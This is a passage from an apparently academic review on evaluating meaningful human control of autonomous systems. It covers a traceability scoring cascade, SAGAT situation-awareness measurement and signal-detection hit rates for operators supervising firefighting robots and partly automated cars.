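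The experts also thought of control as a matter of degree, never fully present or fully absent. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) similarly treats it as a principle to guide design, not an end-state. Being a matter of degree doesn't by itself rule out a threshold. The law limits the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, which also varies by degree. The stronger objection to thresholds is that two evaluators may rate the same operator differently, which is much less of a problem with a blood test.

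The experts were cautious about treating outcomes as evidence of control, because outcomes can be good without control and bad with it. A single outcome therefore proves little, but one expert thought that enough situations would give a good overall picture, and another accepted outcomes as indirect evidence. Verhagen and colleagues accordingly recommend several simulated missions per evaluation. More missions reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the operator approves everything the robot proposes and the robot is usually right, because the outcomes would still be good.

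The experts all disagreed with the statement about overload. They said that misses caused by overload do indicate a lack of meaningful human control, because the operator has more responsibility than capacity. If the operator was unaware of the moral sensitivity, they wanted to know why. Someone who had no means of noticing it should not be held responsible, and responsibility may then lie with a designer or with nobody.

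Most experts also said that the context determines how evaluators should apply the cascade and whether it covers every aspect of tracing. One thought it misses something but could capture the key aspects if it were more specific to the context. Another believed evaluators could test an operator's understanding objectively, by asking what the robot will do in a given scenario and then letting the robot act, but added that this is very hard to generalise. If these experts are right, fitting the cascade more closely to firefighting will leave less of its content usable for automated cars.

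The focus group is evidence of what a few specialists find plausible. Verhagen and colleagues deliberately chose a single group to capture one specialised perspective. Agreement within that group does not establish that a high score corresponds to real control. Establishing that would require scores from actual operators.

### From ratings to measurements

Verhagen and colleagues kept the four aspects and the rule, but wanted to base the ratings on more than opinion, so they attached evidence to each aspect. This evidence included results from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which questions operators during random pauses in a simulation.

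| Aspect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operational control | The planned division of tasks, plus the operator's own report of how much control she felt |
| Involvement | The operator's planned role, plus SAGAT questions about the surroundings |
| Understanding | SAGAT questions about the robot's behaviour and decisions |
| Ability to interact | Hit rate and true discovery rate |
| Moral responsibility | An interview after the mission, plus how many outcomes comply with firefighting guidelines |

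They simplified this for the user study they planned next, in which they would set operational control in advance, measure interaction by the hit rate alone and assess moral responsibility through the interview.

With these additions, "involvement" means something slightly different from what it meant for cars. For cars, the evaluators ask whether and where a human is involved, which may be in the car's design. In the firefighting version, an operator counts as more involved if she knows more about what is going on during the mission. A designer who isn't following the mission could be involved in the first sense but would score nothing in the second.

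Compliance with guidelines is the least convincing piece of evidence in the table. The guidelines include not sending firefighters into a building hot enough for substances inside to ignite by themselves, and evacuating victims first when the location of the fire is unknown and smoke is spreading fast. Verhagen and colleagues use compliance to check whether operators act on their understanding of responsibility, but an operator can follow a guideline out of habit, or break it after careful thought because the case is unusual.

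This measure also transfers poorly. Evaluators in any domain can count how many outcomes comply with a set of rules, but they need rules that people accept, and they need to know who or what complied. If a partly automated car keeps to the speed limit because of its programming, evaluators cannot tell from this whether the driver understands her responsibility. The same problem arises with the firefighting robot whenever the robot itself made the compliant decision.

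### Why a lower score may be easier to repair

All the experts agreed that the individual scores are worth examining as well as the final one. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate why with two imaginary operators. One is overloaded and has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and the other is inexperienced and has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The paper describes which aspects are weak but gives no separate ratings, so the ratings below are one set that fits the description.

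| Aspect | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control (higher of human and robot) | 3 | 3 |
| Involvement | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding | 3 | 2 |
| Ability to interact | 0 | 2 |
| Grasp of moral responsibility | 3 | 2 |
| **Final score** | **0** | **2** |

The overloaded operator understands the robot and her responsibility for it but cannot act in time. If designers raise her ability to interact to 3, her final score rises from 0 to 3. The inexperienced operator has three weak aspects. Raising one or two of them to 3 leaves her final score at 2, because her lowest score is still 2.

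The critical scores alone would be misleading here. The overloaded operator's final 0 carried over from the step before the one for moral responsibility, but because it comes directly after the moral responsibility step, it looks as if she had no grasp of that responsibility.

It is less certain that the overloaded operator's score is easier to improve, as Verhagen and colleagues suggest. They count weak aspects, but the number of low ratings only indicates where to look, not how hard they are to improve. One training course might improve all three of the inexperienced operator's weak aspects, while the obvious remedy for overload, making the robot send fewer messages, could backfire. The overloaded operator relies on the robot's explanations to follow what it is doing, so if designers cut too many, her understanding falls and c3 falls with it.

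### Scores without a common scale

Traceability ratings run from 0 to 5, while SAGAT results and hit rates are percentages. Verhagen and colleagues take the minimum of all of them but don't say how to convert a percentage into a rating, and the choice of conversion can decide the result.

Suppose a fire department compares two designs of the robot, A and B. With A, operators answer 100% of the questions about the robot correctly but catch only 40% of its errors. With B, both figures are 60%. All other ratings are 4 for both designs.

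The simplest conversion gives one point for every 20%. A then gets 5 for understanding and 2 for interaction, so its final score is 2. B gets 3 for both, so its final score is 3 and it ranks above A. If the department instead considers the questions easy and gives only 1 point for 60% correct answers, B drops to 1 and A still scores 2, so A ranks above B even though the operators' behavior hasn't changed.

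A similar choice arises when one aspect has two kinds of evidence. An operator meant to supervise continuously might get 5 for her planned involvement, then answer only 40% of the questions about her surroundings, which is worth 2 points on the simple conversion. Verhagen and colleagues recommend combining such scores but don't specify how. Averaging them gives 3.5, while taking the minimum gives 2. This case is crucial for the inattentive driver, because her actual attention falls so far short of her planned role.

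Scores from two domains are therefore not comparable unless the evaluators used the same conversion. Even then, the percentages depend on how hard the questions are and how obvious the staged errors are, which a conversion formula alone cannot correct. When George and colleagues applied the mix of reports and behavioural measures to cars again, they asked drivers for ratings from 1 to 10 and based most of the questions on the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, which makes comparison even harder.

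If two designs are tested in the same simulator and one is at least as good as the other on every separate measure, its final score will be at least as high under any conversion that gives more points for better results. If the designs have different strengths, as A and B do, evaluators can tell readers more by reporting the separate results and explaining which weakness matters more in a fire.

### Is it enough to score tracing?

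The cascade scores only the tracing condition. Verhagen and colleagues suggest a possible justification for this, taken from Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). That paper criticizes an earlier attempt to make the tracking condition practical by arranging human reasons on a scale, from general values and norms to plans and immediate intentions.

Veluwenkamp objects that this approach confuses two kinds of reasons. A motivating reason is a state of mind, such as a driver's intention to get home quickly. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, as the presence of a victim behind a door counts in favour of searching the room. The scale deals with motivating reasons, but the philosophical theory connecting tracking to responsibility is about normative ones.

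He adds that normative reasons are the same for everybody. The victim behind the door is a reason to search the room for the operator, the commander and the designer alike. Responding to this fact does not make the robot more responsive to one of them than to the others, so its response cannot identify who is responsible for what it does. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracing alone should determine responsibility. If he is right, one could argue that an evaluator only needs to measure traceability.

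The last step is the weak one, because Veluwenkamp's argument is about who is responsible, and tracking may be necessary for control even if it is useless for deciding that. If tracking is necessary as well as tracing, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold, even a perfect tracing score doesn't establish meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise give meaningful human control two aims, to protect safety and to reduce responsibility gaps, and a tracing score mainly serves the second.

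Suppose a rescue robot cannot detect whether a victim is able to walk. Its operator knows this, and knows that she will answer for the consequences, but she sends it in anyway and lets it choose whom to rescue first, although she could intervene. The robot's behaviour traces back to her very well, and she is responsible if it passes by someone who cannot escape alone. Yet neither she nor the robot responds to what is presumably a relevant moral reason. This case is acceptable to anyone who wants meaningful human control only so that somebody is always responsible, but anyone who also wants the system to act on the right reasons must reject it and needs a test of tracking.

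The firefighting method partly provides such a test. Guidelines express some of the relevant moral reasons, and a robot that regularly violates them is probably not tracking those reasons. But a good record in a given set of missions does not establish that a robot is tracking them, as with the image classifier that had learned to detect snow.

Evaluators can test tracking more directly. *CARE-Drive* (2026) presents a framework for assessing whether models that process images and text to make driving decisions respond systematically to explicit reasons that matter to humans. For the firefighting robot, evaluators could run pairs of missions that differ only in one morally relevant fact, such as whether the victim can walk, and check whether the team of robot and operator acts differently. This method would transfer easily to cars, but evaluators would need to vary different facts, and someone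 would still have to decide in each domain which facts ought to make a difference.

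## Situation awareness as a measure of control

Tracing requires someone to understand what the machine is doing. Evaluators cannot observe understanding directly, but they can ask an operator about the situation and check whether her answers are right. Verhagen and colleagues therefore measure situation awareness, which provides evidence for two of the ratings in their cascade.

Most research on situation awareness follows a model by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, with three levels. At the first level, perception, an operator sees on the robot's camera that smoke is coming through a doorway. At the second, comprehension, she understands that the smoke is cutting off a victim's way out. At the third, projection, she expects the room to fill with smoke before the robot can return.

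Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies. They note that researchers still disagree about what situation awareness means. Some critics think that perceiving, understanding and anticipating are too intertwined to separate into levels. Others locate awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays. That view poses a problem for meaningful human control, because the staff and screens of a control room could together hold all the necessary information while no single person understood enough to be responsible. To assess the tracing condition, evaluators have to know what at least one person is aware of.

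### From an operator's goals to test questions

Well before pausing a simulation, SAGAT evaluators analyse the operator's goals and the decisions she must make to reach them. They then work out what she needs to know for each decision, at each of the three levels, and turn this into questions.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in which a human helps 20 simulated robots avoid hazards while they search for a target. One of her goals is to keep the robots safe, which includes deciding whether she can keep them out of a particular hazardous area. To decide this, she needs to know where the hazards are (perception), in which region the swarm has lost the most robots (comprehension) and how many more it could lose in the next few seconds (projection).

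Evaluators pause the simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the screen and ask the operator questions, which she answers from what she knew just before the pause. They compare her answers with the simulator's record, or with the answers of experts who had full information. Her score is the percentage she got right. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear, relevant to the operator's awareness and free of subjective judgment, so that evaluators can easily decide whether an answer is correct.

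The table applies this procedure to the firefighting robot and the partly automated car. Each level has one question about the surroundings and one about the machine, to match the two ratings in the cascade.

| Level | About | Firefighting operator | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Surroundings | Through which door is smoke entering? | In which lane is the nearest vehicle behind you? |
| Perception | Machine | Is the robot searching, extinguishing or waiting? | Is the car steering, or are you? |
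| Comprehension | Surroundings | Can the victim still reach the stairs? | Is the vehicle behind you catching up? |
| Comprehension | Machine | Why did the robot not pass this decision to you? | Why has the car slowed down? |
| Projection | Surroundings | Which room will the smoke reach next? | Will that vehicle be beside you within five seconds? |
| Projection | Machine | If you do nothing, will the robot go to the victim or to the fire? | If you do nothing, will the car change lanes? |

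Evaluators could not ask a driver any of the questions in the operator's column. Moens and colleagues consider this a practical drawback of SAGAT, because each new task needs its own thorough analysis, while self-rating questionnaire items are easier to reuse.

The scores are not comparable either. Suppose the operator and the driver both answer 70% of their questions correctly, but the operator's questions have five possible answers and the driver's have two. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, and k is the share of answers they know, the expected score with n possible answers is k + (1 − k)/n. A score of 70% then means that the operator knew 62.5% of the answers and the driver only 40%. This difference is realistic, since the swarm study used questions with five options, while some questions in the augmented-reality study below only needed a yes or no.

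Evaluators could correct for guessing, but the percentage would still not show which facts people missed. An operator who scores 70% may have missed only the position of some furniture, or may have missed the victim. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, identifies seven factors associated with awareness, and the type of task has the strongest association. So if drivers score lower than operators, the difference may come from the task of driving rather than from the drivers or their cars.

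### How well SAGAT detects differences in awareness

Researchers usually test SAGAT by giving people two displays or two levels of automation that should produce different awareness, and checking whether the scores differ. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and that this rate did not depend on the domain or on participants' experience. In the 64 studies that used the method as intended, the rate was 94%.

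This is the best evidence that the procedure transfers. It shows that evaluators in quite different fields can use SAGAT to tell a better design from a worse one, provided the differences researchers expected were real. Because every comparison was made within a single study, the evidence does not support comparing a driver's score with an operator's.

Using SAGAT "as intended" means freezing the scenario, testing enough people and analysing the results by level or by question. Researchers who bring it into a new field often change these steps. In one study described in *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, participants answered all the questions after the simulation had ended, though it is unclear whether the researchers meant this to be SAGAT. The flight simulator study *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* used 38 questions at six fixed points and added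 the correct answers into one score. A fire department could make the same changes for convenience and leave the method less able to detect differences.

There is much less evidence on reliability. Moens and colleagues mention a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different questions on a test, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers often want at least 0.7. A low value is a good reason not to add all the answers into one score, but it is not necessarily a fault here, because an operator who knows where the victim is may not know what the robot will do next.

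Critics also worry that SAGAT's pauses disturb the task. None of the 11 studies that checked this found that SAGAT harmed performance, although some reviewers still consider it intrusive. With the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the task continues and also record how long people take to answer. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, and it detected expected differences in only 64% of cases.

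The questions asked during a pause could also improve performance artificially, by showing people what to watch for. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, warn that the questions may change where an operator directs her attention for the rest of the mission. This is probably a bigger problem in the car, where the evaluator wants to know how much a bored driver notices. A driver who has just failed to answer a question about the vehicle behind her will be less bored and will check her mirrors.

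Asking people to rate their own awareness avoids SAGAT's pauses, but most studies find no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT scores. People may be reporting their confidence and workload instead. They also tend to rate their awareness higher after a success, even a lucky one.

### Does awareness predict performance?

If awareness matters for control, people with more of it should usually perform better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.46 between SAGAT scores and performance across earlier papers.

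Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that this average left out every correlation that was not statistically significant or close to it. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, for SAGAT and similar measures, the average across these measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that awareness statistically accounts for, which fell from about 21% to about 8%.

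Endsley had also given a paper full marks for prediction if it contained at least one significant correlation. Bakdash and colleagues point out that this criterion is easy to meet. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test is significant about 41% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Most papers would therefore get full marks even though most individual correlations would not be significant.

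Endsley justified the selection by arguing, correctly, that not all awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. An operator's knowledge of the robot's water supply, for example, should help her put out fires but won't help her find victims. But Endsley decided whether a result was relevant by whether it was significant, which makes the argument circular. Researchers could avoid this by using the analysis of the operator's goals to decide in advance which questions should predict which outcomes.

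A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. Individual effects could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60, so awareness predicts performance fairly well in some tasks and not at all in others. In sport, for example, Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much.

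SAGAT could still be a good measure of awareness despite these weak correlations. Wattearachchi and colleagues recall a study in which a new fighter aircraft gave pilots better awareness but mission performance was poor, partly because the pilots had not yet adapted their tactics to what they now knew. The correlations do show that evaluators cannot measure awareness instead of what people do, or treat good performance as proof of awareness.

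### Awareness with ground robots, swarms and augmented reality

Many researchers assume that an operator should ideally know everything all the time. Senaratne and colleagues tested this by interviewing 16 people who had worked with robots repeatedly, for about 90 minutes each. Between them, the interviewees had used robots in ten applications, including searching for disaster victims, picking apples, making aircraft parts and practising surgery.

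All 16 participants said the awareness they need changes during a mission. Fourteen linked it to how critical or difficult the task is, nine to physical danger, and eight to the number of robots each person supervises. Several said they need to know less towards the end of a mission, once they have learned what to expect. Four participants had used similar interfaces to look for casualties in a disaster area and for fruit on a farm, and they needed more awareness in the disaster area because delays there mattered more. A pass mark for situation awareness set on the farm task would therefore be too low for the rescue task, even though the controls were nearly the same.

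Fifteen participants mentioned how well the robot can act on its own. Usually a more capable robot demands less awareness. However, two people who had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes experienced the opposite. They had to notice each change and judge whether it was right, and one described having to "fight for control" by switching back and forth. The firefighting operator is in a similar position because her robot chooses which decisions to pass to her, and she has to check those choices as well as monitor the fire.

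Senaratne and colleagues conclude that evaluators should compare what an operator is aware of with what she needs to be aware of at that moment. She may notice something too late, misunderstand it or miss it. She may also know more than she needs, which can tire her and leave less attention for other tasks, so a perfect score on every possible question is not the right goal.

Fourteen of the 16 participants worked in robotics research or engineering, and most knew their robots very well, so they were not typical operators. "Required" awareness here means the awareness needed for the team to perform well, but responsibility may require more. If a robot almost always classifies victims correctly, the team will do well on most days even if the operator hardly watches, but she will not be able to catch a rare mistake that could endanger someone's life.

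The swarm study measured the link between awareness and performance. Using a tablet, 31 people marked hazards and nudged the robots towards the target. Some hazards appeared in random places, some moved and some spread like a fire. Participants did three tasks, each of them twice. Each task lasted five minutes and included two pauses with 14 questions each.

On the second attempt, people who scored higher on perception and projection tended to get the robots closer to the target (absolute correlations of 0.64 and 0.60), but the correlation for comprehension was only 0.32. The overall SAGAT score correlated moderately with performance (0.58) only when the hazard spread. When the hazards moved, only perception had a moderate correlation with performance. The relationship between SAGAT scores and performance changed this much when only the hazard changed, so there is little reason to expect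 it to be the same for a swarm and a car.

These correlations are probably too high. Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, which is a milder form of the selection that Bakdash and colleagues criticised. Comparing the two attempts supports the measure less. Between attempts, the median distance between the robots and the target fell by about two thirds with randomly placed hazards and roughly quadrupled with moving hazards, but overall SAGAT scores did not change significantly in either case.

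The choice of performance measure matters too. The human's main responsibility was to prevent the loss of robots, but the researchers mostly measured how close the surviving robots were to the target. A participant could lose half the swarm and still score well if the other half arrived.

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, used a real four-legged robot in a room they had filled with tables, chairs and boxes to resemble a disaster site. The robot looked for places that needed human help, and 30 participants followed its directions and solved a word puzzle at each one. Half of them wore augmented-reality glasses that showed the robot's position and path over their view of the room. The other half saw the same information on a phone.

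The researchers paused the task just after each of three staged events: a toy car crossed the participant's path, an obstacle hung at head height, and a person walked in looking at a phone. At each pause, they asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, with one question in each set for each level of situation awareness. At the first pause, for instance, participants had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer and whether it could hit them if they stood still.

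The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but did not improve their understanding of it, their predictions about it or their awareness of the surroundings at any level. The gain in perception came mainly from one question at the first pause, when 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The equivalent questions at the other pauses may have been too easy, since at the third the robot was close enough to hear.

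Eye tracking suggests why awareness of the surroundings did not improve. People wearing the glasses looked at their map much less than the other group looked at their phones, but they spent the time they saved looking at the graphics in front of them. Both groups spent about 30% of their viewing time on the physical room. If Qu and colleagues had reported only an overall percentage, they would have missed this difference between awareness of the robot and awareness of the room. A firefighting operator with a similar display might understand her robot better but still fail to notice smoke around her.

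### Drivers who have to take over

These averages don't establish how well a driver's awareness predicts her response when an automated car needs her to take over. The 0.26 from the larger meta-analysis combines many different tasks, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* combines task performance across complex systems. Taking over a car also allows unusually little time. This could weaken the correlation, because a driver may know exactly where the motorcyclist is and still brake too late, or strengthen it, because she may have no time to make up for what she failed to notice.

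SAGAT is badly suited to settling this with a single drive. If evaluators pause the drive just before the car steers towards the motorcyclist, they find out what the driver knew but warn her about what is coming. If they let the situation run and ask afterwards, she has already seen the motorcyclist. They would do better to give each driver several comparable situations, pausing some at the critical moment and letting the others continue. They could then check whether drivers who knew more in the paused situations also responded better in the uninterrupted ones.

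Researchers cannot stop the traffic on real roads. Eye trackers avoid this problem, and a review of driving studies, cited by Moens and colleagues, links distraction to longer but fewer looks at the important areas. But an eye tracker records where a driver looks, which is evidence of perception at most. A driver can look straight at the motorcyclist and assume that the car has detected the motorcyclist too. Across domains, only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between any eye-tracking measure and SAGAT scores.

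George and colleagues adapted the firefighting method to a simulated car but did not measure situation awareness, so the suggestion that evaluators could use it to assess drivers' understanding still needs to be tested.

### What an aware operator can still lack

Suppose a firefighting operator answers all six questions in the table correctly. She knows that smoke is blocking the victim's way out and that the robot will go to the fire unless she intervenes. She may still see this as a routine choice of route and not recognise that the robot is making a decision about someone's life. One expert consulted by Verhagen and colleagues described such a system as strictly speaking under human control, because the operator is able and authorised to intervene, but not necessarily under meaningful human control.

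Evaluators could add a question about moral weight, such as "Could anyone die because of the decision the robot is making now?" SAGAT depends on answers that are clearly right or wrong. This question is close to factual, but it is much harder to mark an answer about whether a decision is morally sensitive enough to need a human.

Verhagen and colleagues worked with the Rotterdam fire department to design a questionnaire that could supply an answer key. People rate the moral sensitivity of firefighting situations from 1 to 7 and say which features, such as the number of victims, influenced them most. The researchers want to use the ratings to build a statistical model that lets the robot predict when a situation needs a human decision.

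Evaluators need to mark the operator's answers against a key that is independent of that model. If the robot wrongly classified a situation as harmless, a key based on its model would contain the same error, and an operator who saw the danger would be marked wrong for the kind of correction she is there to make. Experienced firefighters could produce the key by judging each simulated situation separately, and evaluators should leave out the situations on which the firefighters disagree.

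The robot's explanations also make SAGAT answers harder to interpret. Verhagen and colleagues want the robot to explain its decisions and the moral context so that the operator becomes more aware of what is at stake, and they suggest using SAGAT to compare explanations. But an operator who has just read that there are two victims can repeat this during a pause without having thought about it. Pausing when the explanation is missing or wrong would better test whether she understands the situation for herself.

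The moral question is usually easier in the car. Almost every driver knows that it matters whether she hits a motorcyclist, so one who knows that the car is about to do so has probably grasped what is at stake. But she may not have time to act. A driver who notices the motorcyclist half a second before the collision could still answer every question about him correctly during a pause, when she has more time than she would on the road. The same percentage of correct answers can therefore overestimate control in both domains, because the operator may not have recognised the moral decision and the driver may not be able to act on it.

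Operators can also run out of time, which is one reason the experts counted misses caused by overload against meaningful human control. SPAM might be useful here despite its lower sensitivity, because its scores partly reflect workload. Critics dislike this, but an evaluator of control also wants to know about workload. An operator who takes twelve seconds to give the right answer when the situation allows five is aware of the problem but cannot control it.

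Authority needs a separate check, because an operator could answer every question correctly and still have no control over the robot if the software does not carry out her commands or her commander has told her never to overrule it. A low score on a fact she needed is strong evidence that she could not have controlled that decision herself, while a high score is much weaker evidence that she could. A low score does not prove that nobody has control, since the robot's behaviour may still trace back to a designer.

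## Hit rates and misses as a measure of control

An operator can know exactly what is happening and still fail to act, so evaluators also need to look at what she does. Verhagen and colleagues propose counting how often she overrules the robot when she should.

The count covers only the decisions that the robot does not hand to the operator. The operator should make some of these herself, because the situation is morally sensitive and the robot has failed to detect this. Whether or not a decision should be hers, she can take it back or leave it with the robot, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented operator who supervises 200 such decisions, 20 of which she should make herself.

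| | She intervenes | She does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Intervention not needed | 18 false alarms | 162 correct rejections | 180 |

With H for hits, M for misses and FA for false alarms, the two rates are:

- Hit rate = H / (H + M) = 16 / 20 = 80%
- True discovery rate = H / (H + FA) = 16 / 34 = 47%

This operator catches four out of five of the robot's errors, but more than half of her interventions are unnecessary.

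Evaluators have to look separately at the cases that needed an intervention. If they added her hits and correct rejections together, she would score 178 out of 200, or 89%. An operator who did nothing for the whole mission would score 90%, because doing nothing is the right response in 180 of the 200 cases.

### Recognising errors and being willing to act

The four outcomes come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Suppose each decision the robot keeps gives the operator an impression of how wrong it looks. The robot's errors look more wrong on average than its correct decisions, but a correct decision sometimes looks worse than an error. The operator therefore needs a criterion, a level of evidence at which she steps in. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust this criterion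 to the payoffs of hits and false alarms.

Her results depend on two things. One is her sensitivity, written d′, which is how well she can tell the robot's errors from its correct decisions. (It has nothing to do with the moral sensitivity of a situation.) The other is her response bias, her tendency to step in or hold back given the same evidence. In the simplest version of the theory, her impressions of errors and of correct decisions follow two normal curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

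d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of situations needing no intervention in which the operator intervened, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

The next table compares her with two other invented operators who supervise the same 200 decisions.

| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | True discovery rate | d′ |
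|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 11 | 4 | 55% | 73% | 2.1 |
| Original | 16 | 18 | 80% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Eager | 19 | 54 | 95% | 26% | 2.2 |

All three recognise errors about equally well. Their hit rates differ so much because each needs a different amount of evidence before acting. A fire department that looked only at hit rates might conclude that a training course had taught its operators to recognise errors, when it had only made them willing to intervene on less evidence.

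Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI decisions in general. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that the task, the system and the person can each affect both sensitivity and response bias. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat monitoring as signal detection. They developed a template for documenting who oversees what and how, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This suggests that the concepts transfer well, but the trials did not compare hit rates between the four domains.

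A miss can result from the failure of any of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for successful oversight. The relevant information may not be on the operator's screen, or she may overlook or misinterpret it. She may lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or there may be no workable way to intervene. An operator who recognises every error but has a broken override button therefore has the same hit rate as one who notices none. Signal detection theory is mainly useful for cases where the operator overlooks or misinterprets information, and for some kinds of reluctance to act.

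### When errors are rare

In a simulator, evaluators can make the robot err in one decision in ten, but errors in real use may be much rarer. Suppose the original operator supervises 10,000 decisions, of which only 10 need her, and her hit rate and false-alarm rate stay at 80% and 10%. She then has 8 hits, 2 misses and 999 false alarms. Her true discovery rate is 8 out of 1,007, or 0.8%, although she is as good at recognising errors as before.

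The general formula, where p is the share of situations that need an intervention, is:

True discovery rate = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

A true discovery rate from a simulator where the robot often makes errors therefore can't be compared with one from a road where errors are rare. An operator would probably intervene less readily once she noticed that the robot was nearly always right. But if she became reluctant enough to cut her false alarms from 999 to 9, and her d′ stayed the same, her hit rate would fall to about 16%.

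The hit rate is less safe to transfer than it looks, because p can affect it through people's behaviour even though p does not appear in its formula. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one that came without any warning. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper treats the effect as suggestive. If the effect is real, a hit rate depends heavily on what happened just before each error, and a simulator with frequent errors will make operators look more vigilant than they would be at work.

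Participants in the same study were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct this. Evaluators therefore cannot count on operators to report their own misses.

Any hit rate is imprecise when it is based on few errors. If an operator catches 16 of a robot's 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from roughly 58% to 92%. With 160 hits out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a design with a true hit rate of 80% and one with 60%, evaluators would need about 80 errors for each design, and more if the same few people supply many of the observations. At one error per 1,000 decisions, that means observing about 80,000 decisions per design.

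Nobody will do this with a firefighting robot, so evaluators have to stage errors. The more errors they stage per mission, the more the operator expects them. It would be better to give many operators one or two errors each, spread over long stretches in which the robot works properly. That is expensive, and it yields a hit rate for the design rather than for any particular operator, but the rate for the design is usually what a designer wants.

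### Agreeing on when intervention was needed

Evaluators can count a miss only if they know that the operator should have intervened. In driving, this is fairly easy to know. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, the driver has to prevent a collision with a motorcycle, and people with very different moral views can agree that she should.

Even a collision shows only in hindsight whether the driver needed to intervene. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator study in which a pedestrian walked towards the road and then either created a hazard or did not. The two versions looked identical until the pedestrian reached the edge of the road. If a driver brakes before that point, her intervention counts as a hit or a false alarm depending on what the pedestrian does next, which she can't know. It seems fairer to ask whether the risk was high enough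 to justify braking at the time, but then evaluators have to decide how much risk is enough.

Moral sensitivity has no equivalent of a collision, so researchers have to construct a standard. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, did so in several steps. They first chose four decisions from firefighting:

- whether to continue searching for victims or switch to containing the fire
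- whether to extinguish the fire first or evacuate victims first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a badly injured victim

Expert firefighters from Rotterdam then named the four features that matter most for each decision, such as the number of victims, the temperature and how long the building can burn before it collapses. In a survey, 54 people read two versions of each situation, rated its moral sensitivity from 0 to 6, and described which changes to the features would have changed their rating. This produced 1,153 data points. Each person's eight ratings account for only 432 of these, so most presumably came from the altered situations that participants imagined.

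The researchers fitted a regression model to the ratings for each of the four decisions. For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating, the predicted moral sensitivity is:

M = 2.20 + 0.31 × (number of victims) − 0.41 (if smoke spreads at normal speed) − 2.22 (if it spreads slowly) + 1.73 (if the source of the fire is unknown)

With three victims, fast-spreading smoke and an unknown source, M is 4.86. Once the team finds the source, M falls to 3.13.

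The researchers still needed a threshold of moral sensitivity above which a human should decide. The survey had also asked people to rate, from −3 to +3, how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision. Comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2, so the researchers used that as the threshold. They acknowledge that it is subjective because there is "no absolute ground truth" about when a human should decide.

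This standard is much better than a guess, but it makes odd distinctions near the threshold. Suppose the robot or its operator must decide whether to send in firefighters when a victim is far from the source of the fire and the temperature is above the safety limit. The model gives 4.22 if the building could collapse in 45 minutes and 4.07 if it could collapse in 48. If the operator leaves both decisions to the robot, the first counts as a miss and the second as a correct rejection, though a difference of three minutes hardly seems to matter morally.

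Verhagen and colleagues expect researchers could use the same procedure in other domains with different models. An evaluator of a care robot, for example, could ask nurses which features matter and have people rate situations on a ward. The four firefighting models would be useless there. The threshold of 4.2 probably would be too, because people may be more or less comfortable with a robot that gives out medicine than with one that fights fires.

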